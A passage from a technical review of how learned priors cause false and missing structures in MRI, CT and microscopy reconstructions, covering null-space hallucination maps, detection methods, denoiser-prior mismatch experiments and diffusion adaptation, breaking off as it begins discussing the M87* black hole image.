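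Networks trained end to end can still transfer well. *UEPS* (Zhou, Shang and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark of ten test sets that differ from the training data in anatomy, viewing direction, contrast, manufacturer, field strength or coils. Its unrolled network outperformed earlier unrolled, end-to-end, diffusion and untrained methods on all ten. Most unrolled networks use a map of each coil's sensitivity in their forward model, and an error in the map affects every later step. One of the main changes in the new network is to drop the maps and reconstruct each coil's image separately. If that change accounts for much of the gain, then some failures that seemed to come from a prior tied to one anatomy came from a badly estimated forward model.

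## False and missing structures in brain scans

A reconstructed brain slice can have a high SSIM and still contain a blood vessel the patient does not have. Subtracting the true image from the reconstruction reveals the vessel, but not whether the prior, the noise or a fault in the forward model produced it. Bhadra and colleagues used the null space to isolate the prior's contribution. They then used scans of adults and children to compare a network trained on adult brains with two methods that use no training images.

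### Two maps of false structure

The pseudoinverse A⁺ turns readings into an image without adding anything from the null space. For a single-coil MRI scan, this means setting the skipped readings to zero and applying the inverse Fourier transform. Applying the forward model A to an image x, and then A⁺ to the result, gives A⁺Ax, the part of x that the measurements determine. The rest, x − A⁺Ax, is the null-space part. For the wider null space, which includes very faint patterns, a truncated version of A⁺ separates the two parts in the same way.

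With x̂ for the reconstruction and y for the readings, the two hallucination maps are

measurement-space map = A⁺Ax̂ − A⁺y

null-space map = (x̂ − A⁺Ax̂) − (x − A⁺Ax).

Suppose an instrument records only two sums from a four-pixel image, pixel 1 plus pixel 2 and pixel 3 plus pixel 4. The null space consists of the images in which each pair adds up to zero, and the pseudoinverse splits each sum equally between its two pixels. The true image is (2, 2, 2, 6), with a bright spot in the last pixel, so the readings are 4 and 8. A network returns (3, 1, 4, 6).

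| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Pixel 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True image | 2 | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| Measured part of the true image | 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Null-space part of the true image | 0 | 0 | −2 | 2 |
| Network's image | 3 | 1 | 4 | 6 |
| Measured part of the network's image | 2 | 2 | 5 | 5 |
| Null-space part of the network's image | 1 | −1 | −1 | 1 |
| Measurement-space map | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
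| Null-space map | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 |
| Ordinary error map | 1 | −1 | 2 | 0 |

In the left pair, the network gave different values to two pixels that are actually equal. This error doesn't change the reading, because 3 + 1 is still 4. In the right pair, the network's pixels add up to 10 instead of 8 and differ by 2 instead of 4. The measurement-space map shows the error in the sum, and the null-space map shows the error in the difference. These two errors cancel at the last pixel, so the ordinary error map is zero there.

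The measurement-space map needs only the readings and the forward model, so a hospital could compute it for any patient. It also reflects noise, because A⁺y contains all the noise in the readings and a method that removes noise well will differ from it. A data-consistency step can remove measurement-space errors without the true image. The null-space map requires the true image, because the readings don't contain the missing part, so it is a tool for test data where the true image is known.

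Bhadra and colleagues add a rule that the null-space map is zero wherever the method left the null-space part at exactly zero. Because the pseudoinverse uses no prior, its image (2, 2, 4, 4) then counts as having no hallucinations, although it spreads the bright spot over two pixels. The rule can make the map change abruptly between nearly identical images. If a method returned (2, 2, 3.99, 4.01), its map would show errors of 1.99 and −1.99.

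Attributing everything in the null-space map to the prior slightly overstates the prior's role, because a network computes the null-space part from the readings. In the two-pixel example, suppose the image is (1, 0.9) and a faulty receiver reports 1.5 for the first pixel. The learned rule then puts 1.35 in the second, which is wrong by 0.45 even though the prior suits this image perfectly. Poor training can also cause null-space errors.

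### Adults and children

Bhadra and colleagues trained a U-Net on 2,500 slices of adult brains from fastMRI to turn the zero-filled image from a simulated scan into the true one. The scan used a single coil and recorded a third of the lines of k-space. They compared the U-Net with TV and with an untrained network of the same architecture.

The team tested all three on 69 adult images and on 69 images of children from a study of epilepsy surgery. They also disturbed the phase of the test readings to imitate a scanner that deviates slightly from the forward model. In one adult slice, this disturbance created the same false structure in all three reconstructions. The structure appeared in the ordinary error map but not in the null-space map, as expected, because no prior had caused it.

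To find coherent false structures in the null-space maps, the team smoothed each map, kept the strongest 5% of its pixels and dropped regions smaller than 100 pixels. They then measured the SSIM inside the remaining regions, and the table shows the medians.

| Test images | U-Net trained on adults | Total variation | Untrained network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | 0.84 | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| Children | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.76 |

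On adult scans, the U-Net added the least false structure and kept fine structures that the other two methods, which use no training images, smoothed away. On children's scans it lost this advantage, and in one scan it produced distinct false structures that neither of the other methods did. The children's images do not seem to have been harder to reconstruct, because the other two methods scored slightly better on them than on the adult images. The children's scans also came from different machines, so the U-Net's drop in performance cannot be attributed to anatomy alone.

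The procedure keeps the top 5% of every map, so it flags roughly the same area in a good reconstruction as in a bad one. The scores therefore measure how bad each method's worst regions are, not the number of false structures.

### Real details that disappear

Researchers disagree about whether a missing detail is a hallucination. *DREAM* (Xia, Bayerlein and colleagues, 2025), a position paper on nuclear medicine, recommends using the word only for realistic abnormalities that a system adds, and classes the removal of a real lesion as an ordinary error. Other papers call both hallucinations. A learned prior can cause both errors, since it makes some structures likely and others unlikely.

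In *On instabilities of deep learning in image reconstruction*, Antun, Renna and colleagues (2019) added playing-card symbols and a line of text to images, simulated the scan, and checked whether the additions were still visible in the network's reconstruction. They also ran a method with a hand-written prior on the same readings, to check whether any loss came from the network or the scan. CT researchers have run similar tests with artificial lesions.

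One CT network, trained only on images of ellipses, lost every symbol and letter added to its test images. An MRI network trained on heart scans kept them all, although its training set contained nothing like them and it was tested with 25% of the measurements instead of the 33% it was trained for. A network trained on brain scans blurred them badly with 20% of the measurements, and one trained on knee scans did moderately well with 15%.

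A detail can therefore survive reconstruction even if it was not in the training set. The heart network also had more data than the other two MRI networks, which may explain part of the difference. A comparison that changed only the training images would have been more informative. Antun and colleagues could have made one, because they had a second CT network with the same architecture as the ellipse network but trained on medical images. They did not include it among the four networks they compared in this test.

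They note that the knee network had trouble with detail in general, not only with the symbols. Zalbagi Darestani and colleagues found the same pattern in fast MRI, using both artificial features and small, clinically relevant ones in real scans. The methods with the best overall scores were also the best at recovering small features, though each struggled in particular regions of the image. This fits the finding that networks trained on normal brains did as well on abnormal regions as networks whose training data included abnormalities. A missing detail often means that the whole image is too smooth. The ellipse network, which had the narrowest training set, is the clearest case of a prior erasing features that were absent from the training data.

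The worst-case disturbances from the earlier dispute about stability also come from this paper, and they have little to do with learned priors. Antun and colleagues search for a tiny r that makes

‖f(y + Ar) − f(y)‖

as large as possible, where f is the network. The search measures how steeply the output depends on the readings, whereas a learned prior affects ordinary readings from an ordinary patient. The two-pixel rule is wrong by 1.9 on the image (1, −1), yet it is perfectly stable, because a small change in the reading changes its answer by only 0.9 times as much. Conversely, the heart network kept every symbol but was highly unstable to the designed disturbances. Antun and colleagues report that networks that did very well on one of the tests tended to do badly on the other. Classical methods can also fail when somebody designs the disturbance for them, as the knee experiments showed.

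### What radiologists saw in the fastMRI challenge

The 2020 fastMRI challenge is better evidence of what happens with patients' scans. *Results of the 2020 fastMRI Challenge for Machine Learning MR Image Reconstruction* (Muckley, Riemenschneider et al., 2020) describes 19 submissions from eight groups in three tracks: fourfold acceleration, eightfold acceleration, and fourfold acceleration on scanners from manufacturers not in the training data. Six radiologists compared the top three entries in each track with the fully sampled images and ranked the entries by how well they showed disease.

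False structures appeared in each track. At fourfold acceleration, one network drew a vessel that did not exist, possibly because surgical staples had distorted the magnetic field nearby. At eightfold, another drew a bright line that looked like a cleft filled with cerebrospinal fluid, and blurred the edge of a tumour-like mass. On a scan from another manufacturer, a third network drew a false sulcus (a groove in the brain's surface) or a large vessel. Some networks also replaced an abnormality with a normal-looking structure, such as a sulcus or a vessel, so the image both lost a lesion and gained a false structure.

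The fourfold and eightfold tracks used scans from the same hospital system and manufacturer as the training set, which had thousands of scans. Networks can therefore invent anatomy even in scans like those they were trained on. The best entries also checked their images against the measurements, so the errors probably lay mostly where the measurements were weak. But the staples suggest that errors in the physics and the prior can combine. In at least one example, Muckley and colleagues saw signs that later layers had turned an artefact from an early layer into normal-looking anatomy.

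The images with false structures had high SSIM scores, so SSIM did not reveal these failures. It was still a good guide to which entry was best overall. In 16 of 18 cases, the entry with the highest SSIM also got the best average rank from the radiologists. Heckel and colleagues conclude that review by radiologists is the best safeguard at present. But the radiologists in the challenge could compare each reconstruction with the fully sampled image, which they would not have in practice.

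Radiologists in both the eightfold track and the track with unfamiliar scanners commented that none of the images would be acceptable. The clinical review *Prostate MRI Using Deep Learning Reconstruction in Response to Cancer Screening Demands* warns that the risk of hallucination grows with acceleration. It adds that excessive smoothing can remove real texture and produce a false "charcoal sign", a smudged appearance that suggests cancer in part of the prostate.

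### Comparing small patches with a reference

Muckley and colleagues knew of no automatic way to detect hallucinations. Several groups have since proposed methods, most of which need a true image.

Kc, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *sFRC for assessing hallucinations in medical image restoration*, work at the US Food and Drug Administration. Their method slides a small window over the reconstruction and a fully sampled reference, and calculates how well the two patches agree at each spatial frequency. For two patches with Fourier transforms F₁ and F₂, the agreement at one frequency is

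FRC = Σ F₁F₂* / √(Σ|F₁|² × Σ|F₂|²),

where the sums run over a ring of stripes with the same spacing in all directions, and * marks the complex conjugate. Agreement is high for broad patterns and falls for finer ones. The method finds the frequency at which it drops below a set level, and flags the patch if this happens too early.

Someone has to choose the setting that defines "too early". For brain scans, Kc and colleagues tuned it on one child's scan until the flagged patches matched the null-space maps of Bhadra and colleagues. They then applied it to four more scans from the same set, reconstructed with the same adult-trained U-Net. The table also gives the Hellinger distance, which measures how far apart two distributions are. Lower values should be better.

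| Reconstruction of four children's scans | PSNR, dB | SSIM | Hellinger distance | Patches flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All readings | 30.54 | 0.96 | 0.264 | 1.0% |
| Half the readings, zero-filled | 29.23 | 0.95 | 0.240 | 11.2% |
| A third of the readings, zero-filled | 27.67 | 0.92 | 0.233 | 30.6% |
| A third of the readings, U-Net | 28.18 | 0.93 | 0.230 | 21.9% |
| A third of the readings, TV | 28.13 | 0.93 | 0.223 | 21.4% |

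The U-Net and TV have similar percentages of flagged patches, as in the earlier study of children. The third row shows that the method does not isolate the effect of the prior. A zero-filled image contains no hallucinations by the definition of Bhadra and colleagues, yet it has the most flagged patches, because blur and aliasing also reduce agreement with the reference. The percentage therefore measures local errors from any cause. Kc and colleagues did not count false alarms systematically, but they found a region that both their method and the null-space maps had missed, and others that only one of the two had caught.

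Kc and colleagues also tested a network that sharpens coarse CT slices. It had trained on smoothly processed images, and the 12,032 test patches came from a single patient. The method flagged 451 patches with the same smooth processing and 787 with sharper processing, so a change in software alone raised the count by about three quarters. A more advanced network had a PSNR 2 to 3 dB higher, but the method flagged more patches, 502 and 901. Kc and colleagues acknowledge that some of the increase could be false alarms. They had also tuned the method on five slices from the same patient, so a new patient would have been a stricter test.

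The number of flagged regions depends heavily on the settings. For a CT reconstruction from 36 views, one setting flagged none. A stricter setting with smaller patches flagged several, where a medical officer confirmed errors such as a distorted bowel.

### Measuring invention against noise

The null-space map is blank when there is no null space, as with a microscope that records every pixel with some noise. A generative network that removes the noise can still invent structures. Tivnan, Yoon and colleagues (2024) designed a measure for this case in *Hallucination Index* and tested it on electron microscope images of cortical neurons.

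One way to measure hallucinations is to simulate 64 noisy recordings of a true image and have a diffusion model clean up each one. The distribution of the results is then compared with a reference that cannot contain hallucinations, the true image plus ordinary noise as strong as the noise left in the reconstructions. The index is the Hellinger distance between the two distributions, which is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they do not overlap.

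On 1,000 test images, running the diffusion model for more steps lowered the mean squared error but raised the index of invented structure. Both were lower when the recordings had less noise. Stopping early leaves some noise in the picture but adds less invented structure.

The index has a peculiar behaviour for clean images. For a single pixel whose average is off by d, where the reconstructions and the reference both have noise with standard deviation σ, it equals

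√(1 − exp(−d²/8σ²)).

For an error of 1, the index is 0.34 if σ is 1 and almost exactly 1 if σ is 0.1. As σ approaches zero, the index approaches 1 for any error. Tivnan and colleagues acknowledge that every method that claims to return a noiseless image scores 100%. The index therefore cannot rank such methods, which include most of the networks in the fastMRI challenge. Xia and colleagues add that nobody knows what value is clinically unacceptable, and that the index gives a false spot the same weight wherever it lies in the body.

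In the table of children's scans, the Hellinger distance is highest for the fully sampled images, which contain the fewest errors. Tivnan and colleagues had tested their index on only one type of diffusion model, so this comparison applies the idea outside its original setting. Still, it shows that a low distance is not evidence of a faithful image.

### Calibrated margins of error

Li, Rosellon-Inclan and colleagues (2025), in *CHEM*, set error margins by calibration rather than by comparison with noise. They split each image into wavelets, each with a strength called its coefficient. On held-out images with known truth, they measure the network's error in every coefficient and choose a margin wide enough to cover 99% of the errors. This procedure, called conformal calibration, guarantees that in a new image from the same source, the true value of a given coefficient lies outside its margin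 at most 1% of the time, whatever the distribution of the errors.

The score is how far the true value falls outside the predicted range. If the network predicts 5 with a margin of 2, the range is 3 to 7, so a true value of 9 scores 2 and a true value of 6 scores 0. The method needs true images both to set the margins and to compute the score. Unlike the null-space map, it does not need the forward model.

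In tests on blurred images of galaxies, a U-Net with 7.8 million weights and a network with 21,673 had similar mean squared errors, but the smaller network had a much better hallucination score. After a certain point in the U-Net's training, its error kept falling while its hallucination score got worse. In a test on enlarged photographs, a diffusion method had a good mean squared error but more regions with high hallucination scores than simple interpolation.

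The margins depend on the network, so one that makes large errors everywhere gets wide margins and can score better than an accurate network that occasionally makes a big mistake. Even a good network has a few coefficients outside their margins, so a score above zero does not prove that the image contains a false structure. The guarantee holds only for images like those in the calibration set, which makes it weakest on unfamiliar images.

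Li and colleagues compared their wavelet map with the null-space map on one galaxy image. The two maps shared only about 6% to 10% of their most suspicious pixels (the top 1% in each map), which is 5.6 to 10.9 times the overlap expected by chance. The null-space map spread over nearly half the image and the wavelet map over about 2%. Without an agreed list of true hallucinations, the comparison cannot show which map is right.

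### A warning without the true image

Of these methods, only the measurement-space map works on a new patient whose true image is unknown, and it misses everything in the null space. *Towards Distribution-Shift Uncertainty Estimation for Inverse Problems with Generative Priors*, the study that trained a prior on the digit 0, tries to provide a warning for such patients by checking whether different sets of measurements lead to the same image.

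For example, suppose a prior applied to the four-pixel image has learned only uniform images, so it makes the two pixels in each recorded sum equal. From the sums of pixels 1 + 2 and 3 + 4, it reconstructs (2, 2, 4, 4). If the instrument instead records 1 + 3 and 2 + 4, the result is (2, 4, 2, 4). The disagreement at pixels 2 and 3 is a sign that the prior does not suit the image, since a uniform image would have come out the same both times. But both reconstructions give 4 for the last pixel, where the true value is 6, so comparing them does not reveal that error.

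The digit study used 11, 22 or 33 views of images with 784 pixels, and compared ten random sets of views for each of 100 test digits. Each view gave 22 readings, so even a scan with 33 views had fewer readings than pixels.

According to the study, a familiar image with more noise than the training images could trigger a false alarm, and the test cannot detect an unfamiliar feature that leaves no trace in the readings. The study gives no threshold or false alarm rate. It simulated a new scan for each set of views, but a patient usually has only one scan, which would have to supply all the subsets. Each subset would then have fewer views than the full scan, so its reconstruction would depend more on the prior.

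If the reconstructions disagree, the study suggests taking more measurements until they agree. This adds back some of the time or X-ray dose that the learned prior had saved.

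## Denoisers as learned priors: what they absorb and what happens when they are mismatched

Plug-in reconstruction represents the physics with a formula and the prior with a separate denoiser, so an experimenter can replace only the denoiser and attribute any change in the image to the prior.

### Why removing noise requires a prior

Suppose an instrument records every pixel and adds Gaussian noise of variance s, so that y = x + noise. A network trained with squared error to recover x from y approaches the conditional mean, as a reconstruction network does. For Gaussian noise, Tweedie's formula gives another way to write that mean:

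best estimate of x = y + s × ∇ log p(y).

Here p(y) is the probability density of noisy images, which is the distribution of the training images blurred by the noise. The score, ∇ log p(y), points in the direction where the density rises fastest. The denoiser's correction is therefore a step towards more probable images, and the training images determine which images are more probable.

Kadkhodaie, Simoncelli and colleagues (2023) derive the formula in a few lines in *Generalization in Diffusion Models Arises from Geometry-Adaptive Harmonic Representations*. The density p(y) is the sum, over all clean images x, of the probability of x times a bell curve centred on x. The logarithm of that bell curve has the gradient (x − y)/s. Averaging this over the clean images that could have produced y gives the gradient of log p(y), which is (average x − y)/s, and rearranging gives the formula.

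Suppose a pixel is either black (0) or white (1) with equal probability, and adding noise with a standard deviation of 0.3 gives a value of 0.7. The score at 0.7 is about 2.25, so the best estimate of the original pixel is 0.7 + 0.09 × 2.25 = 0.90. If all greys between 0 and 1 were equally common, the best estimate would be 0.62. A denoiser trained on black-and-white images therefore turns a grey pixel nearly white, which is correct for the images it was trained on.

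Kadkhodaie and colleagues also show that a denoiser's excess error, summed over all noise levels with suitable weights, limits how far its implied distribution of images can be from the true one. A denoiser that was ideal at every noise level would therefore determine the whole distribution. Diffusion models use this to generate images.

### Putting the denoiser into a reconstruction

A common plug-in algorithm repeats two steps:

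z = x − η Aᵀ(Ax − y)

new x = D(z).

The data step moves the image towards agreement with the readings, and then the denoiser D moves it towards images like those in its training set. Venkatakrishnan and colleagues proposed this idea in 2013.

The two-pixel example shows how a denoiser that has never processed a measurement can fill in a missing value. The instrument measures the first pixel as 1 and does not measure the second. The two pixels have correlation 0.9 in the training images, and the denoiser was trained with noise of variance 0.1. The best denoiser for those images sets the second pixel to 0.225 times the first pixel plus 0.725 times its own current value. The reconstruction starts from (1, 0), and each data step resets the first pixel to 1. The second pixel is 0.23, 0.39 and 0.51 after the first three rounds and converges to 0.82.

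The conditional mean is 0.9, but the algorithm settles below it because the denoiser also shrinks everything a little. In general, the second pixel settles at 0.9/(1 + s), so the result depends on the strength of the denoiser. Stopping early also changes the result. Denoising strength and the number of rounds both affect how much of the image comes from the prior, and both need tuning.

### From copying images to learning a distribution

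A denoiser with millions of weights could also just store its training images. To find out when this happens, Kadkhodaie and colleagues trained denoisers on sets of 1 to 100,000 face photographs, reduced to 80 by 80 pixels. For each set size, they removed near-duplicates, drew two sets with no image in common, and trained a U-Net with 7.6 million weights on each. Both networks then generated a face from the same random noise.

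| Training images per network | Faces generated from the same noise |
|---|---|
| 1 to 100 | Each network produces a near copy of one of its own training images |
| 1,000 | Similar to a training image, with distorted regions |
| 100,000 | Both networks produce nearly the same face, which is in neither training set |

With 100,000 training images, the denoising error on new faces also matched the error on the training faces at every noise level. The two networks did not always agree. In one example, they started from the same noise, diverged about halfway through, and ended at different faces.

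The number of training images needed depends on the task and the network. Two smaller networks of a different design, with 700,000 weights each, agreed after each was trained on 20,000 bedroom photographs of 32 by 32 pixels. Larger images require more training examples, but the number needed grows more slowly than the number of pixels.

Two networks trained on sets with no images in common agree because the sets come from the same distribution and the networks have the same architecture and training procedure. Their agreement therefore rules out memorisation of particular images, but both may still have learned the same wrong distribution. Kadkhodaie and colleagues looked for such an error using images for which they knew what the ideal denoiser would do.

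One set contained images of a single disc that varied in position, size and two brightness values, five numbers in all. At low noise, the ideal denoiser keeps only the five corresponding kinds of change and removes everything else. The trained network also kept wave-like patterns along the edge of the disc and across the background, so it left more noise than necessary. Another test applied the same random rearrangement of pixels to 100,000 face images. An ideal denoiser would do as well as before, since it could undo the rearrangement first, but the network did much worse.

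Part of a denoiser's prior comes from its architecture, which favours smooth regions and regular contours whatever the training images contain. This bias suits photographs, and it probably explains why untrained networks could reconstruct images of knees and brains. The rest of the prior comes from the dataset. A denoiser trained on faces still has a prior specific to faces even when it no longer copies its training images. Similarly, two networks trained on separate halves of a digit dataset could agree closely with each other and both be wrong on images of clothes.

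### Exchanging the prior while the physics stays fixed

Astronomers have swapped priors in this way for the black hole M87*, but in a simulation the true image is known. In *Learned Regularization for Sparse-View CT*, Mohammed Abo Oraig simulated a small CT scanner that takes 20 views of 28-by-28-pixel images. He trained denoisers of the same design on either handwritten digits or Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small pictures of clothes. He trained each three times from different random starting weights and inserted it into the same algorithm. The table shows the average PSNR lead over TV, in dB, at moderate noise. Both methods keep pixel values between 0 and 1.

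| Test images | Denoiser trained on digits | Denoiser trained on clothes |
|---|---|---|
| Digits | +3.4 | +1.4 |
| Handwritten letters | +1.7 | +0.4 |
| Clothes | −3.1 | +2.2 |
| Standard simulated head | −4.6 | about 0 |

The deficit on the simulated head was 4.3 dB against a version of TV without the limits on pixel values. Tuning happened to select the same denoising strength and five rounds for every denoiser in this comparison, so only the denoiser's weights differed. Results for the three copies varied by at most about 0.3 dB, far less than the difference between digits and clothes. Retuning the digit prior over 45 combinations of strength and rounds never brought it up to TV's accuracy on clothes.

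The clothes prior transferred better than the digit prior. The single-pixel example suggests this may be because clothes contain many greys, while digits are almost black and white. In phase retrieval, the networks trained on photographs and on digits differed in a similar way. But clothes also have more varied shapes, and with only two training sets Abo Oraig could not separate the two explanations.

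Most of the digit prior's extra error compared with TV was in dimensions that the scan measures reasonably well, so a map of null-space errors would have missed most of it. The scan misses 79 of the image's 784 dimensions completely (the null space) and registers another 240 at less than 5% of the strength of the best-measured pattern. The remaining 465 dimensions contained 93% of the extra error on clothes and 89% on the simulated head.

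A prior can spoil measured parts of an image because each data step moves a pattern only part of the way towards its measured value. For a pattern registered at 30% of the maximum strength, the step covers 9% of the remaining distance per round, or 38% of the total after five rounds, and the denoiser largely determines the rest. More rounds do not solve this, because the denoiser acts in every round. On clothes, the digit prior reached 16.6 dB after five rounds and 13.8 dB after 400, against 19.6 dB for TV.

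Such errors are hard to detect from agreement with the readings. On digits, with the correct prior, the squared error grew by 64% between round 5 and round 400, while the mismatch with the readings changed by only 2.5%.

Abo Oraig also kept the digit prior fixed and made the physics wrong, by giving the algorithm view angles that were all off by 4 degrees. The plug-in method lost 4.0 dB on digits and TV lost 1.6 dB. The plug-in method's loss came from the rotation that a constant angle error produces, since its image scored 24.1 dB against a digit rotated by 4 degrees, as good as with the correct angles. When the angle errors were random, with a standard deviation of 4 degrees, the plug-in method lost 1.8 dB and stayed 3.0 dB ahead of TV. Moderate errors in the physics therefore did less harm than the wrong training images.

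### Lesions that vanish and lesions that appear

A reconstruction with higher PSNR can still lose a small lesion. Abo Oraig added faint bright spots of eight types to the test images, reconstructed each image with and without its spot, and measured the contrast, meaning how much brighter the spot's location was than its surroundings. The detection score is the share of image pairs in which the version with the lesion had the higher contrast, so 0.5 is chance. A false blob is a lesion-like spot in a reconstruction that isn't in the true image. The table gives the results for one small, high-contrast lesion type, with TV limited to values between 0 and 1.

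| Denoiser and test images | Detection, TV | Detection, plug-in | False blobs per image, TV | False blobs per image, plug-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digit prior on digits | 0.90 | 0.69 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| Digit prior on clothes | 0.92 | 0.82 | 0.09 | 0.43 |
| Clothes prior on clothes | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.03 | 0.01 |

A matched prior produced clean images but often removed the lesion. On digits, it kept 28% of the lesion's contrast, against 65% for TV, even though its PSNR was more than 3 dB higher. A mismatched prior added structure instead. Abo Oraig's headline comparison for clothes is 0.43 false blobs per image with the digit prior against 0.03 with TV, but that TV was run without limits on pixel values. The digit prior's rate is still nearly five times that of the fairer version, which has those limits. The digit prior made more false blobs than this version for seven of the eight lesion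 types, but fewer for the smallest and faintest type (0.38 against 0.48).

### The same comparison on real CT slices

Abo Oraig then trained a denoiser of the same design on 8,960 chest CT slices and tested it on one slice from each of 40 other patients, with 30, 60 or 120 views at each of three radiation doses. The plug-in method lost the large advantage it had in the digit experiments. Its PSNR ranged from 0.93 dB below to 0.33 dB above that of TV run for 300 iterations, and its SSIM was lower in eight of the nine conditions.

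It detected inserted lesions better than this TV in all nine conditions, and the difference was statistically significant in six. But it was never significantly better than filtered back-projection with a smoothing filter, the simplest method in the comparison. TV detected lesions less well than filtered back-projection in every condition, although its PSNR was up to 2.3 dB higher. Choosing by PSNR would therefore have favoured the method that was worst at showing these lesions.

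The prior seemed to invent few structures on real slices. It left between 0.24 and 1.38 false blobs per slice in the four conditions with tabulated counts. The strongest mostly appeared in the same places in the TV and back-projection images, so they probably came from noise and streaks in the data. With only 40 slices, though, the study could easily have missed a rare invented lesion.

These results have other limits. Abo Oraig worked alone, used one small eight-layer denoiser, and trained it only once on the chest scans. He added analyses after seeing earlier results and specified none in advance. The results also depended heavily on tuning. With 60 views at full dose, the prior was 0.85 dB behind TV in an early comparison, but only 0.17 dB behind after he improved the starting image and tuned on 20 slices instead of 6. A better denoiser might have beaten TV. The digit experiments are stronger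 evidence about mismatch because he swapped only the weights.

### When the wrong prior does little harm

A mismatched prior can still produce a correct reconstruction. *Weak Diffusion Priors Can Still Achieve Strong Inverse-Problem Performance* (Jia, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) reconstructs faces with a diffusion model trained on bedrooms. The model turns random noise into an image in only three denoising steps. The software searches for the starting noise whose image best fits the measurements, and it sets aside some measurements to decide when to stop. The first image was a rough bedroom with straight edges and box-like shapes, and it became the correct face as the fit improved.

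This worked when the measurements included many pixels spread over the image, but failed when a large block was missing or the measurement was a very coarse version of the image.

A theorem by Jia and colleagues describes the difference. Suppose the prior consists of M candidate images, each with a little Gaussian variation around it, and the weights of any two candidates differ by at most a factor C. If the second-best candidate fits the m readings worse than the best by at least δ per reading, the probability that the posterior selects anything but the best is at most

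C × M × exp(−δm).

With a million candidates, C = 1,000 and δ = 0.01, the bound is about 4 × 10⁻³⁵ for 10,000 readings, so how the prior weights the candidates hardly matters. For 1,000 readings the bound is far above 1 and gives no guarantee. When a block is missing, two candidates that differ only inside the block fit the readings equally well, so δ is zero and extra readings outside the block don't help.

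The theorem allows priors to disagree about how likely each candidate is, but they must give every candidate some probability. A digit prior that gives clothes almost no probability can have a very large C. Jia and colleagues also found that models trained on faces and on bedrooms had learned almost the same correlations between nearby pixels. Both are photographs, so a bedroom model has learned a good deal about the texture of a face. Digits and clothes seem to have less in common, which may be why the digit prior failed on a scan that had slightly more readings than pixels.

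### Adapting a diffusion prior to one scan

When the prior is wrong and no suitable training images exist, the scan itself can help correct it. In *Steerable Conditional Diffusion for Out-of-Distribution Adaptation in Medical Image Reconstruction*, Barbano, Denker and colleagues (2023) used a diffusion model trained only on images of random ellipses to reconstruct a real walnut from 60 X-ray views. The reconstructed walnut contained small ellipses.

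The remedy is similar to test-time training. At each denoising step, the method estimates the clean image, applies the forward model, and adjusts the network to reduce the mismatch with the recorded measurements. It keeps the original weights fixed and trains a small correction to each layer, which increases the number of weights by 0.5% to 2.5%. The correction's small size makes it harder to fit noise, and switching it off restores the original prior. In the walnut image the ellipses disappeared, although some fine details came out smoother than in the true image.

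The table gives average PSNR in dB for simulated scans with 60 views.

| Training images | Test images | Without adaptation | With adaptation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abdominal CT | Abdominal CT | 39.55 | 39.73 |
| Ellipses | Abdominal CT | 30.82 | 33.98 |
| Simulated brain scans | Abdominal CT | 29.83 | 34.58 |
| Abdominal CT | Chest CT | 31.20 | 34.21 |
| Ellipses | Chest CT | 31.80 | 33.42 |
| Ellipses | Ellipses | 36.91 | 36.02 |

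Adaptation gained between 1.6 and 4.8 dB on unfamiliar images. The largest gain somewhat overstates the benefit, because another method scored 32.24 dB with the brain prior without adaptation. On abdominal scans, the adapted ellipse prior was still 5.6 dB behind the unadapted abdominal prior, so its RMSE was nearly twice as large. Adapting to one scan recovers part of the benefit of training on the right images. Adaptation also lowered the score by almost 1 dB on ellipses, where no correction was needed.

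The abdominal prior may itself be imperfect. It was trained on 3,839 slices, which is closer to the 1,000 images at which the face networks still partly copied their training data than to the 100,000 at which their outputs agreed. The threshold could be quite different for CT slices, however.

Adaptation gave a smaller gain on brain MRI at eightfold acceleration, from 24.59 to 26.01 dB with the ellipse prior. Barbano and colleagues warn that it may fail when the measurements contain too little information, and that it can overfit them. It also depends on a correct forward model. When Thomsen and colleagues reconstructed their plastic plate from real measurements, a mismatch between the forward model and the actual physics made the sampler misplace three fine holes. Adapting a network to such measurements could build the same error into the prior.

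Plug-in denoisers can be adapted in a similar way. *Prior Mismatch and Adaptation in PnP-ADMM with a Nonconvex Convergence Analysis* (2023) reports that further training on a few images of the new kind is effective, for example when a denoiser trained on breast tissue is used to reconstruct painted portraits. *Overcoming Distribution Shifts in Plug-and-Play Methods with Test-Time Training* (2024) adapts the denoiser using only the measurements and reports results comparable to those of a matched prior.

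Training on ordinary denoising may not be the best way to adapt, though, because the intermediate images a denoiser receives during reconstruction contain streaks and blur as well as random noise. *Domain Adaptation of Mismatched Proximal Denoiser for Plug-and-Play Image Reconstruction* (2026) instead trains the denoiser to behave like a matched one on these intermediate images, and reports better reconstructions than training with ordinary denoising error.

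Adaptation is also slow. Barbano and colleagues needed about 48 seconds per slice with adaptation and 6 seconds for the same kind of sampling without it. A CT volume can have a thousand slices, which would take more than 13 hours at the slower rate. *Toward a Foundation Plug-and-Play Prior for Computed Tomography Reconstruction* (2026) therefore trains one diffusion denoiser on a broad range of images and uses it unchanged for every scan setting. *Cross-Distribution Diffusion Priors-Driven Iterative Reconstruction for Sparse-View CT* (2025) trains across several sources and sometimes hides the conditioning information during training, to encourage the network to learn anatomy that the sources share.

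Broad training may help less in the laboratory than in simulation. Thomsen and colleagues' mixed prior beat the specialised one by 5 dB on simulated scans of a plate's idealised design. It lost most of that lead on real measurements, and also on simulated scans from a full reconstruction of the actual plate.

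## The M87* black hole image under different learned priors

Researchers could check nearly every reconstruction described so far against a true image, usually a full scan or the input to a simulation. They cannot do this for M87*, the black hole at the centre of the galaxy M87. In 2019 the Event Horizon Telescope (EHT), a worldwide network of radio telescopes, published a picture of it that shows a ring around a dark centre, brightest in the south. The ring is about 40 microarcseconds (11 billionths of a degree) across, and even an array as wide as the Earth can barely resolve it. Astronomers therefore need another way to tell which parts of the picture come from the measurements.

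### Five sites and very few readings

Each pair of telescopes measures the strength and position of one striped pattern in the sky, much like a reading in MRI. Telescopes farther apart measure finer stripes, and the pattern changes slowly as the Earth turns. *First M87 Event Horizon Telescope Results. IV* (2019), the collaboration's imaging paper, reports that seven stations at five sites observed M87* on four days in April 2017, with between 7 and 25 short scans per day.

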